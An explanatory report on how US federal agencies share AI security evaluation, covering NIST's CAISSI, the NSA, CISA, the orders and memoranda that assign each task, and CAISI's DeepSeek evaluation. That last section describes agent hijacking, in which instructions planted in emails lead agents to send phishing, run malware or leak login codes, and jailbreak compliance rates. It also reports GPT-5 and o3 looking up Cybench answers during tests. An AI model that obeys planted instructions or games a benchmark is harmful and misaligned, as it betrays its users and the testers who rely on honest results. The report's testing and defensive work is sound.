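# How US federal agencies divide the work of evaluating AI security risks, including in critical infrastructure

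## What is federal AI security work, and who takes part in it?

Federal artificial intelligence (AI) security work consists of evaluating what AI models could help attackers do, finding weaknesses in AI systems in use, and writing guidance to reduce both risks. The work is shared among a standards institute, an intelligence agency, a cybersecurity agency, several large departments, and a longer list of bodies that are each responsible for one part of the economy, such as power, banking or health. Most of these agencies are older than the technology and took up AI security as an extension of their existing work, which is one reason their tasks overlap.

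### Four kinds of work

The most visible kind of federal AI security work is model evaluation, in which testers measure what an AI model can do, often before its developer releases it. For example, they may test whether the model can find and exploit an unknown flaw in software, or whether it gives a novice real help towards making a chemical weapon.

Writing standards and guidance is slower work. A recent example is *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened for public comment on November 24. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the administration's new official term for AI.) Uplift is the extra ability to do harm that a model gives a person, compared with the tools they already had.

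Sector evaluation starts from an industry instead of a model. It assesses the risks that AI poses to the power supply or hospitals, for example, whether operators or attackers use it. Defence is a separate kind of work that includes patching networks, passing on warnings and helping victims after a break-in. Defenders do not, strictly speaking, evaluate anything, but they need the results of evaluations and often work for the same agencies as the evaluators.

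Model evaluation and sector evaluation can require very different knowledge, as the power grid shows. If a new model can find flaws in the software that controls electrical substations, a tester can establish that in a laboratory with a copy of the software, without a utility's involvement, and can compare the model with a skilled person or older tools. A utility might also install an AI tool to keep generation matched to demand from minute to minute. This tool may be useless for hacking and show nothing worrying in any test of cyber capability. It could still contribute to a blackout if it misjudged a heat wave unlike anything in its data, if an intruder fed it false meter readings, or if the staff no longer remembered how to run the system by hand. Judging those risks depends much more on knowing the control room, the backup procedures and the neighbouring grids than on skill in testing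 models.

The two kinds of evaluation overlap because anyone assessing the grid must also consider attackers' tools. The model's tester may know which versions of the substation software have flaws, but not which utilities run them or whether those utilities can patch without shutting equipment down. The usefulness of the testers' findings therefore depends largely on whether they reach the people who know the grid.

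### The agencies

NIST, a standards body in the Commerce Department, takes measurements and writes technical guidelines but cannot make companies adopt them. In *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, NIST describes its AI evaluation centre of that name as industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial systems. CAISSI leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign rivals' models for backdoors and other covert behaviour. American developers show it their unreleased models by agreement.

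The National Security Agency (NSA) is an intelligence agency inside the Defense Department. It collects foreign signals intelligence and also protects national security systems, the government networks that carry classified or military information. Its director can issue binding directives for those networks but has no general authority over private firms. The agency contributes classified knowledge of the methods skilled attackers use to AI testing.

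Congress created the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency for defence, within the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) in 2018. CISA can issue binding operational directives to other civilian agencies. One that officials described in June 2026 would have agencies plan first for the most devastating attacks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *New CISA directive will reshape how agencies prioritize cyber risks, official says*). CISA can mostly offer a power company or a hospital only advice, warnings and free services. That will change somewhat once it completes the rules under a 2022 statute that requires operators to report serious cyber incidents. Those rules were close to completion in late September 2026, but key details were still uncertain (Poireault, 2026, *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*).

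The Department of Energy has seventeen national laboratories, including the ones that design nuclear weapons. In November 2025 President Trump assigned it the Genesis Mission, a programme that, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), joins the laboratories' supercomputers and data into one platform for AI research. The department also has responsibilities in the energy sector. It does not set the everyday security rules for electric utilities, but the secretary can issue orders to them in a grid emergency.

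The Treasury has no laboratories comparable to those of others in the group, but it takes part because it is responsible for helping the financial sector manage its risks. Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, which set up classified cyber testing of AI models and a voluntary early-access scheme, gave it a leading role. One of its bureaus, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises banks, but the department itself does not.

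Only regulators can ordinarily compel private operators to act. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves mandatory reliability and cybersecurity standards for the high-voltage grid. The Food and Drug Administration, part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), can keep an unsafe medical device off the market, and bank supervisors can order a bank to repair its controls. Each regulator's authority is limited to its industry, so the energy commission can hold a utility to a standard but cannot make an AI developer hand over a model. In general, regulators do not test general-purpose AI models, and the agencies that do cannot compel the developers to cooperate. The National Cyber Director and the science adviser, both in the White House, coordinate the agencies' work but do no testing themselves.

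### Statutes, orders, memoranda and agreements

How lasting an agency's task is depends on the kind of document that assigns it, and a statute passed by Congress is the most durable kind. A statute can bind private companies as well as agencies, and it stands until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down. A president can request a smaller budget for an agency created by statute, such as CISA, or leave its posts empty, but cannot abolish it alone.

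An executive order is a written directive from the president telling executive branch officials to take or stop some action. According to Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, each order has a number, appears in the Federal Register (the government's official gazette) and cites the authority behind it. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens with the usual wording, "By the authority vested in me as President by the Constitution". An order binds agencies, but it can reach a private company only where Congress has already given the president some power over that company. It also cannot supply new money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that Executive Order 14409 relies on existing appropriations, and that it was unclear how the agencies would pay for some of the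 new tasks.

A new president can rescind a predecessor's executive order by signing another. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, his administration's main AI order, on October 30, 2023, and President Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025. However, the Congressional Research Service found that some tasks in the 2026 order resemble those in the rescinded one.

A presidential memorandum also directs agencies and has much the same legal force as an executive order, but the president need not publish it in the Federal Register, and national security memoranda may be classified in whole or part. Their titles change with the administration. President Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 21 in 2013, President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 22 in 2024, and President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, on AI in national security work, on June 5, 2026.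 A president can revoke them as easily as an executive order, though outsiders may find the revocation harder to notice.

A voluntary agreement is the weakest of these instruments, since a company that stops cooperating breaks no law. Yet most of the government's access to unreleased models depends on such agreements. Under earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, NIST was to receive major new models before and after their release. The Congressional Research Service noted that these agreements did not cover all the leading companies or provide for informing the public about the tests. It saw a similar weakness in the early-access scheme of June 2026, which does not cover major developers that decline to take part. The administration sees the voluntary basis as an advantage. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that when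 the White House announced an accord with AI companies on September 29, 2026, the vice president praised working with them instead of regulating them.

Several of these instruments often apply at once, and one can end while another remains in force. In March 2025 DHS used its own directives to end the arrangements under which officials and infrastructure companies had held confidential discussions since 2006. The agencies responsible for each sector kept their role because it is set in statute. DHS did not propose a replacement for the arrangements until July 2026, according to *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework* (Geller, 2026).

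### Critical infrastructure and its sectors

Congress set the legal definition of critical infrastructure in 2001, shortly after the September 11 attacks. It covers physical and virtual systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that losing them would cripple security, the national economy, or public health or safety. This wording is open to interpretation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), DHS's first national database grew from 160 assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks. A later, stricter list of priority assets had 1,404 entries in May 2021.

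Officials have since shifted some of their attention from individual assets to functions, such as keeping electricity flowing when some plants fail. Focusing on functions suits AI better, because a load-balancing program serves a critical function even though it would seem out of place on a list of vital assets such as dams.

The government divides critical infrastructure into sixteen sectors. Each has a sector risk management agency, the federal department or agency responsible for helping that sector manage its risks, and CISA coordinates the agencies. According to CISA's *Section 9002(b) Report*, Congress wrote these agencies into law in the defence act for 2021. Before that, they were called "sector-specific agencies" and existed only under presidential directive. The current assignments, listed in CISA's *Sector Risk Management Agencies*, date back to President Obama's 2013 directive.

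| Sector risk management agency | Sectors in its charge |
|---|---|
| DHS alone | Information technology; communications; nuclear reactors, materials and waste; dams; chemical; critical manufacturing; emergency services; commercial facilities |
| DHS with the Department of Transportation | Transportation systems |
| DHS with the General Services Administration | Government services and facilities |
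| Department of Energy | Energy |
| Treasury | Financial services |
| HHS | Healthcare and public health |
| HHS with the Department of Agriculture | Food and agriculture |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Water and wastewater |
| Defense Department | Defense industrial base |

The list of sectors is old but has not changed. DHS raised the possibility of adding space and the bioeconomy in 2022, and a council of thirty departments and agencies then reviewed the whole structure. The Congressional Research Service (2024) noted that Biden's 2024 memorandum added no sector and kept the existing agencies in charge. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service still counted sixteen sectors. It also warned of possible change, because Trump had called in March 2025 for states and localities to take over more of the responsibility, and the policy documents to carry that out had not yet appeared.

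DHS is solely responsible for eight critical infrastructure sectors and shares responsibility for two more, and CISA does most of that work. AI has no sector of its own, but its developers fit most naturally in the information technology sector, which falls under DHS.

Some sector risk management agencies also regulate their sectors, but others do not. The Environmental Protection Agency regulates drinking water, and HHS contains the Food and Drug Administration. DHS is the risk management agency for the nuclear sector, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses the reactors. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA in the Driver's Seat Over Critical Infrastructure* oversimplifies by describing sector risk management agencies as non-regulatory in general.

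### Changes of name

Official documents use different names for some federal bodies depending on when they were written. NIST's evaluation centre began as the AI Safety Institute under Biden. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, and announced the change in *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. Dropping the word "safety" matched what the Congressional Research Service calls an apparent shift in federal policy, away from matters such as aligning AI with human values and towards security against attack. In September 2025 Trump gave the Defense Department a secondary title, the Department of War.

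The largest change came on September 29, 2026, when Trump signed Executive Order 14434. It directs agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old words, according to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* by the law firm Wiley (2026). The science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had until November 28 to propose a new legal definition to put before Congress. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has predicted that Congress will not adopt the term.

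For now the order defines "super intelligence" using the existing statutory definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives that people set. Technologists usually mean something much narrower by superintelligence, a still hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. The official definition covers the utility's load-balancing tool, which is far from superintelligence in the technologists' sense, so readers can't infer how capable a system is from the term's use in a federal document.

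Agencies have adopted the new "super intelligence" vocabulary unevenly. The State Department extended it to emails, speeches and official titles but left legal language unchanged (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026, *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications*). The Department of Energy announced research awards to advance "Super Intelligence" for science, but half of the twelve projects it listed had "AI" in their descriptions (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Dickey expects that organisations will have to manage both vocabularies (*AI by any other name?*).

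CAISSI got its present name from the same change of vocabulary. The centre was still using the name CAISI when it assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16, 2026, but NIST was using CAISSI by November 24. The centre's page uses "SI" throughout its mandate but still has "CAISI" in its news items. The page lists the Department of Defense among the centre's partner agencies.

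## Which orders and laws gave each agency its task?

Presidents Biden and Trump assigned most of this work between October 2023 and June 2026, almost entirely through documents that a successor can cancel. Biden gave the AI centre at NIST a central role in testing models. Under Trump, the NSA's role grew, the Treasury gained a role in testing, and several of Biden's assignments ended with no public replacement.

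### Executive Order 14110

Section 4 of Biden's order of October 30, 2023 contained most of its tasks concerning dangerous models, and the Commerce Department received the most demanding ones. NIST, which is part of the department, had to write guidelines for testing models, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find faults. The department also had to require any company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to report how it protected the model from theft and what its own red-teaming had found.

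Biden required private developers to submit the reports, using a power Congress had already granted. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president demand information from industry for national defence.

Other departments had narrower tasks. The Energy Department had to build tools for testing whether models could help someone make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or threaten energy supplies. Homeland Security had to study how AI might make attacks with such weapons easier, and the agencies responsible for each critical infrastructure sector had to assess AI's risks in that sector. CAISI does not appear in the order. The Commerce Department announced the centre two days after Biden signed, so from the start it depended on the department's decision and had no statute of its own.

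Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025 through Executive Order 14148, which cancelled dozens of Biden's directives. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls the policies he ended "overreaching and harmful". Commerce lost the compulsory reports before it had finished the regulation that would have made them routine, and Trump's order of June 2026 relies on voluntary cooperation instead. The guidelines that NIST had published stayed available, because rescinding an order stops further work under it but does not withdraw finished work. Three days after the rescission, Trump told officials to review everything done under the old order and to write an action plan within 180 days.

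### How the 2024 memorandum split model testing

Biden's order had also called for a separate document on AI and national security. On October 24, 2024, Biden signed that document, the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25). It divided the testing of models by type of danger, and then by whether the testers needed classified information.

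| Danger | Unclassified testing | Classified testing |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | CAISSI | NSA |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Energy Department | Energy Department |
| Chemical and biological weapons | CAISSI | No single lead; the Energy Department, Homeland Security and CAISSI to draw up a plan |
| Models acting on their own in harmful ways | CAISSI | No separate assignment |

Only the Energy Department was assigned to test for nuclear risks. Testers must know the correct answer to a question about weapon design to judge whether a model has answered it correctly, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 keeps most such knowledge secret. The department's nuclear weapons agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration, had to build facilities that could run both kinds of test, with automated question sets and a way for experts to probe a model by hand. It then had to complete a first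 evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it, including tests of versions that its staff had modified to perform better.

In cybersecurity, CAISSI would test what a model could do with public knowledge, while the NSA's AI Security Center would measure how far a misused model could speed up offensive operations. The division of work was least settled for chemical and biological risks. CAISSI led the unclassified tests, but for the classified ones Biden first asked for a roadmap, partly so that foreign governments would not mistake the experiments for weapons work. Homeland Security had to supply threat information, judge whether proposed tests were feasible and help interpret the results. CISA had to keep applying CAISSI's guidance in critical infrastructure.

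Every agency that tested AI systems for safety had to send CAISSI the results within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information. If any agency found that a model could seriously endanger the public, CAISSI had to tell the developer. It also had to report to the president each year on the test results and whether the testing methods were good enough. CAISSI was not responsible for evaluating AI systems that agencies wanted to use for national security purposes; each agency had to evaluate those itself.

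The memorandum did not oblige developers to hand over their models. CAISSI had 180 days to seek pre-release tests of at least two frontier models, "subject to private sector cooperation". The NSA and the Energy Department had 120 days, until February 21, 2025, to build their testing capabilities. That deadline fell a month after Biden left office, and the other testing deadlines were later still. The memorandum is much better evidence of how the Biden administration wanted to divide the work than of what the agencies did.

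### The changes of 2025

Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 but left in force the memorandum that relied on it. For more than sixteen months, agencies therefore had instructions that depended on a rescinded order. CISA's duties, for example, came partly from section 4 of that order and partly from Biden's separate 2024 memorandum on critical infrastructure.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick redefined CAISI's role in a departmental statement, without a new order or law. The centre kept much of its 2024 assignment, including its role as main contact for developers and its lead in unclassified testing. Lutnick's list of risks did not include models acting on their own, though his wording allowed for other risks. He also dropped the tests for discrimination, privacy and free expression that Biden had allowed for, and added the job of assessing foreign rivals' models.

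The AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. The White House's own summary stresses its call to remove burdensome regulation, but the plan also assigned security work, mostly by naming an agency to lead each item:

- CAISSI was to lead the evaluation of frontier models for national security risks, together with agencies that had expertise in cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. It was also to lead the search for backdoors and other weaknesses in rivals' AI systems used in American critical infrastructure.
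- Homeland Security was to set up a centre through which infrastructure companies could share information about threats to AI, and to issue guidance on AI-specific flaws. CISA's instructions for responding to cyber incidents were to take account of AI.
- The Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and NIST were to write technical standards for high-security AI data centres.

CAISI gained the most from the plan as written. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists the plan as "enacted", which makes it sound more binding than it was. The plan recommended policy actions but gave no agency new legal powers or money. Agency heads still had good reason to follow the recommendations, since they came from the president's staff.

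### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

The balance among the agencies shifted in the first week of June 2026. On June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which put the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and gave NIST only a consulting role. Three days later he signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). Its main purpose is to get AI from several suppliers into military and intelligence use faster, under contracts that prevent any company from switching off or altering a system without the government's approval.

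The Commerce Department has no part in it. Biden had addressed his 2024 memorandum to the Secretary of Commerce among many others, but Trump left the secretary off his list, and neither the department nor NIST appears anywhere in the text. The security tasks went mainly to the defence and intelligence agencies:

- The NSA, acting for the Defense Secretary, and the director of national intelligence had 120 days, until October 3, 2026, to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security.
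- The same two officials and the Defense Secretary had until the same date to write a strategy and baseline security practices for AI across the national security agencies, in coordination with Homeland Security, Energy and the Treasury.
- The director of national intelligence was to give priority to collecting and analysing information on foreign AI that threatens the United States. This overlaps with CAISSI's work on rivals' models, and the memorandum does not connect the two.

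The tests that Biden divided among agencies in 2024 concerned how people could misuse commercial models, while those in Trump's memorandum chiefly concern whether the systems that soldiers and intelligence officers use are reliable, controllable and secure. A model that is excellent at sorting satellite images might pass every test under the memorandum and still give a stranger dangerous help with a pathogen. Outsiders also can't easily check whether the agencies met the October deadline, because White House officials review the test methods first and parts of them may stay classified.

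#### Securing data centres

Trump gave the Defense and Energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the NSA's AI Security Center 120 days to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the most advanced American AI. A trained model is a very large file, so a thief can steal it by copying that file from a data centre. Another threat is malicious distillation, in which an attacker asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a cheaper copy on the answers.

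The agencies may share intelligence on threats with these companies, run joint red-team exercises, help vet staff and pay for security research too expensive for a company alone. They may also help strengthen the physical and digital security of data centres, and offer the kind of technical support that defence contractors already receive. All of this is optional for both the agencies and the companies. The memorandum sets no minimum security standard for private data centres. The Congressional Research Service interprets the partnerships as supporting the aims of Executive Order 14409.

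This group does not include CISA, although its parent department is responsible for the information technology sector, or NIST, which the 2025 plan had assigned to help write standards for high-security data centres. To keep agencies from approaching the same company separately, the memorandum requires only that they coordinate "when practicable".

A separate clause on the government's own computing gave the science adviser and the budget director 90 days to plan high-security AI facilities and a test range for national security uses. Construction depends on money from Congress.

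### What remains of the 2024 memorandum

Section 3(f) of Trump's memorandum "rescinds and replaces" National Security Memorandum 25 and its "associated guidance". Each of the 2024 assignments therefore remains in force after June 5, 2026 only if another document or law supports it.

The cyber assignments currently have the strongest official basis. Executive Order 14409 gives the NSA a new and stronger basis for its classified testing, and has the agency's director decide which models count as covered frontier models. CAISSI continues its unclassified testing based on Lutnick's statement and its agreements with developers. But it no longer has a presidential instruction to do this testing, and has therefore lost its status as lead tester for the whole government.

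Neither of Trump's June documents requires the Energy Department to evaluate commercial models for nuclear danger. The memorandum mentions the department's Genesis Mission, but only as a way of applying AI to national security missions. The department keeps its statutory responsibility for nuclear weapons and the secrets surrounding them, and the memorandum expressly preserves such authority, so its laboratories can still test models if they have the money and the developers agree. The department no longer has a duty to do so, and the 30-day timetable and yearly report to the president have also ended. Classified chemical and biological testing is in a similar position but has a weaker foundation, because the 2024 memorandum had ordered only a roadmap and a pilot project.

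CAISSI has also lost its role as the hub. Neither June document requires agencies to send it their test results within 30 days, or makes it the channel for government warnings to developers about dangerous models. This may be the most consequential loss, because agencies can keep testing out of habit or professional interest but have less reason to send their findings to another department now that the rule has lapsed.

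Trump's memorandum called for a classified annex by September 3, 2026, and that annex could contain any of the missing assignments. Biden's memorandum also had a classified annex, but he set out how agencies would divide testing in the public part, where developers could see which agency would approach them.

### The accord of September 2026

The accord that Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on September 29, 2026 gives no task to any government body. *Trump Signs 'Super Intelligence' Executive Order, Industry Accord* (Edwards, 2026) reports that each company is responsible for the safety of its own technology and that the auditors are to be independent outsiders, who need not come from an agency. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, as *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes. It does mention that the measures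 might one day become law, but *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls this reference vague.

The government could still check whether the companies keep their word, but by early November the administration had not said how it would do so, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The article, by the Associated Press, also describes a change in CAISSI's position that is not based on any published document. Two former officials said that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House would not discuss the centre, but said that Trump had formally set up a "Super Intelligence Force" and had asked his council of science advisers for a report on risks.

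### Who can change each task

Congress has legislated on parts of this work, mostly before the current generation of models existed. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 was part of the same defence act that put the sector risk management agencies into law. It added a section to the US Code that directs NIST to develop AI standards and a voluntary framework for managing AI's risks, according to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. That section does not mention CAISI, which did not yet exist, so a future president could close the centre, but only Congress could relieve NIST of its standards work.

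Testing before release has no comparable protection. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service pointed to a House bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, that would require such testing for certain models, but Congress has not passed it. The public may also learn little about arrangements like the early-access scheme under Executive Order 14409. Officials and the main developers agreed on a voluntary framework for the scheme at the White House in early August, but Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government was not publishing it.

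In the table, "in force" means that the instrument still stands, which is no proof that the agency has done the work.

| Task | Agency | Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI standards and risk framework | NIST | **Statute:** National AI Initiative Act of 2020 | In force | Congress |
| Binding cyber directives to civilian agencies | CISA, for Homeland Security | **Statute:** Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 | In force | Congress |
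| Helping each sector manage its risks | Sector risk management agencies | **Statute** for the role; mostly presidential directive for who has which sector | In force | Congress for the role; the president for most sector assignments |
| Unclassified testing of commercial models | CAISSI | Commerce Department statement of June 2025; voluntary agreements | In force, without the 2024 memorandum behind it | President or Commerce Secretary |
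| Classified measurement of cyber capabilities | NSA, Treasury and CISA | Executive Order 14409 | In force; deadline was August 1 | President |
| Early access to covered frontier models | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary framework agreed in August; kept private, as Nolan reported | President; any company can withdraw |
| Clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury, with the NSA and CISA | Executive Order 14409 | In force; deadline was July 2 | President |
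| Test methods for AI in national security use | NSA and director of national intelligence | National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 | In force; deadline was October 3 | President |
| Helping companies secure models and data centres | Defense, Energy, director of national intelligence and NSA | National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 | In force; deadline was October 3 | President; any company can decline |
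| Sharing information on threats to AI with infrastructure companies | Homeland Security | AI Action Plan of July 2025 | A recommendation | President |
| Nuclear and radiological testing of models | Energy Department | 2024 memorandum; **statute** for control of nuclear secrets | Duty to test rescinded; statutory authority remains | President for the testing; Congress for the authority |
| Classified chemical and biological testing | Energy Department, Homeland Security and CAISSI | 2024 memorandum | Rescinded; no public replacement in the June documents | President |
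| Sending test results to CAISSI within 30 days | All agencies that test AI for safety | 2024 memorandum | Rescinded; no public replacement in the June documents | President |
| Checking that companies keep the September accord | None named | Voluntary accord | No announced plan by early November | President, within existing law |

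## What does the standards institute evaluate, and with what powers?

CAISSI tests commercial models for dangerous abilities and security flaws, and compares American models with foreign ones. It cannot force a developer to hand over a model, delay a release or fix a flaw. Its most detailed tests of American models therefore depend on the developers' consent, but it can download many Chinese models and test them without permission. Its older publications use the name CAISI.

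### The mandate

NIST lists six tasks for the centre, the first of which is guidance. CAISI works with other NIST staff on best practices for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and helps industry write voluntary standards. By March 2026 it had drafted guidelines on running automated tests and published work on the statistics of test results and on monitoring AI systems after release, according to NIST (2026). It was also planning guidelines on preventing distillation and on securing AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. NIST has since added practices for handling incidents while a developer is training or evaluating a model.

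The second task is to run unclassified tests on commercial models, under voluntary agreements with their developers. Two more tasks concern foreign AI. One is to measure how capable American and rival systems are, how widely people use the foreign ones, and who is ahead. The other is to look for weaknesses, hidden behaviour and foreign influence in rivals' systems. These are separate tasks because a model's capability does not determine whether it is safe to install.

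CAISI must also develop tests jointly with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies. Its last task is to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and to work with NIST staff towards American dominance of international AI standards. The centre therefore promotes the industry whose products it tests. The focus areas that its chief of staff presented in March 2026 begin with spreading AI through the American economy and encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, and list securing AI after these.

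Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ruled out a regulatory role for the centre from the start. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that he described it as a place where people could ask whether someone had checked a model, and added "we're not going to regulate it".

### Agreements with developers

Anthropic and OpenAI made the first agreements in August 2024. The centre later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On May 5, 2026, NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

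A signatory gives the centre access to its models before and after release, and waives its terms of service, which would normally forbid a customer from trying to break a model's safeguards. In return, the centre shares its results with the company in confidence so that the company can improve those safeguards. Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that developers often also supply versions with some or all of the safeguards removed. These versions help testers measure what a model can do, because a model that refuses to write an attack program may still be able to write one, and an attacker may later find a way round the refusal.

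The agreements also allow testing in classified settings and let experts from other agencies take part through the TRAINS taskforce, an interagency group that CAISI chairs. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Separate agreements with research groups such as METR, RAND and SecureBio give it private test sets and data on how AI is spreading.

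If a developer refuses to sign an agreement, or signs and then withholds a model, CAISI can only wait for the release and test the public version like any customer, with the company's filters in place and under its terms of service. It then can't measure the model's full ability or warn anyone before the release.

Models with open weights are different because the company publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone can then run the model on their own computers. DeepSeek, the Chinese company that the centre evaluated first, publishes its weights, as does its competitor Z.ai. Evaluators may still have limited access if they test a model before its weights are published. When Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released the model but not yet the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary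 Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the way Moonshot hosted the model limited the choice of tests, and it bases its estimate of overall cyber ability on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

### The DeepSeek evaluation, step by step

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for the centre to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results where appropriate. The first such evaluation appeared on September 30, 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4).

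The evaluators ran DeepSeek's published weights themselves instead of using the company's online service. They tested the models on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Some benchmarks were public, and the centre had built others privately with universities and other agencies. Thirteen measured performance, in areas such as mathematics, programming and hacking. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all benchmarks. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more.

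The security tests covered two kinds of attack, jailbreaks and agent hijacking. In a jailbreak, the user words a request to get past the model's refusals. In agent hijacking, as CAISI explains in a later research post, someone other than the user plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent mistakes them for part of its task. For example, an agent asked to summarise the morning's messages might forward a password to a stranger.

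Evaluators test for hijacking by giving an agent a legitimate task in a simulated workplace, planting malicious instructions in its data, and checking whether it carries them out. In experiments before the DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI used AgentDojo, a public test framework from ETH Zurich with simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tools. In the simulated DeepSeek tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on users' login details. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions.

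Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, gave further figures from the full evaluation.

| Test | DeepSeek | American models | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles solved) | 40% (V3.1) | 74% (GPT-5) | Ticong |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software faults repaired) | 55% | 63–67% | Ticong |
| Hijacked agent tries to steal two-factor login codes | 37% (R1) | 4% | Ticong |
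| Complies with overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% | NIST |
| Repeats misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, in English | 5% (V3.1) | 2–3% | Ticong |
| The same, in Chinese | 12% (V3.1) | 2–3% | Ticong |

The widely noticed "12 times" figure is hard to interpret without the underlying rates. The ratio would be the same for 12% against 1% as for 48% against 4%, but the difference would matter to a company deciding whether to let an agent read its email. The login-code result is more informative. More than a third of attempts turned the DeepSeek agent against its user, compared with about one in 25 for the American models, and both rates are worrying for a system that reads hundreds of messages a day.

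The centre also found that one American model, which Ticong identifies as GPT-5-mini, cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance. Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

### What the design can and cannot show

The evaluation is good evidence that these DeepSeek models, as published, were easier to hijack and jailbreak than the American models they were compared with. The gaps are too large for the choice of test to explain. This finding is useful to a business that wants to build an agent on a downloaded model.

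The evaluation is weaker evidence about DeepSeek's own app, because the evaluators did not test the service the company runs. The app also sends users' data to servers in China, a separate problem that a test of downloaded weights can't measure. The jailbreak result doesn't tell us much about determined criminals either, because anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its refusals altogether. A higher refusal rate would mainly have protected businesses from misuse by their own customers.

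Eric Hartford, who has a stake in the argument because he develops models without built-in refusals, attacked the evaluation in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He pointed out that it gave no evidence of backdoors, spyware or data theft in the weights. This fairly corrects anyone who took "security shortcomings" to mean sabotage, though backdoors are hard to find and the tests were mostly for other problems. He also complained that the centre compared DeepSeek with no other open models, which is only partly right because the comparison included gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI publishes. But it left out other well-known open families such as Llama and Mistral, so it is hard to tell whether the weakness is specific to DeepSeek or comes from spending less on safety training, as many open developers do.

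Hartford also objected to the private benchmarks because outsiders cannot check them. But models can find the answers to public benchmarks online. When CAISI reviewed transcripts of its own tests, it found that GPT-5 had looked up solutions to Cybench challenges in three instances, and o3, an older OpenAI model, in one. It found no such case for the DeepSeek models it checked. Removing these few instances would not close a gap of 34 percentage points, but they do inflate the American models' results.

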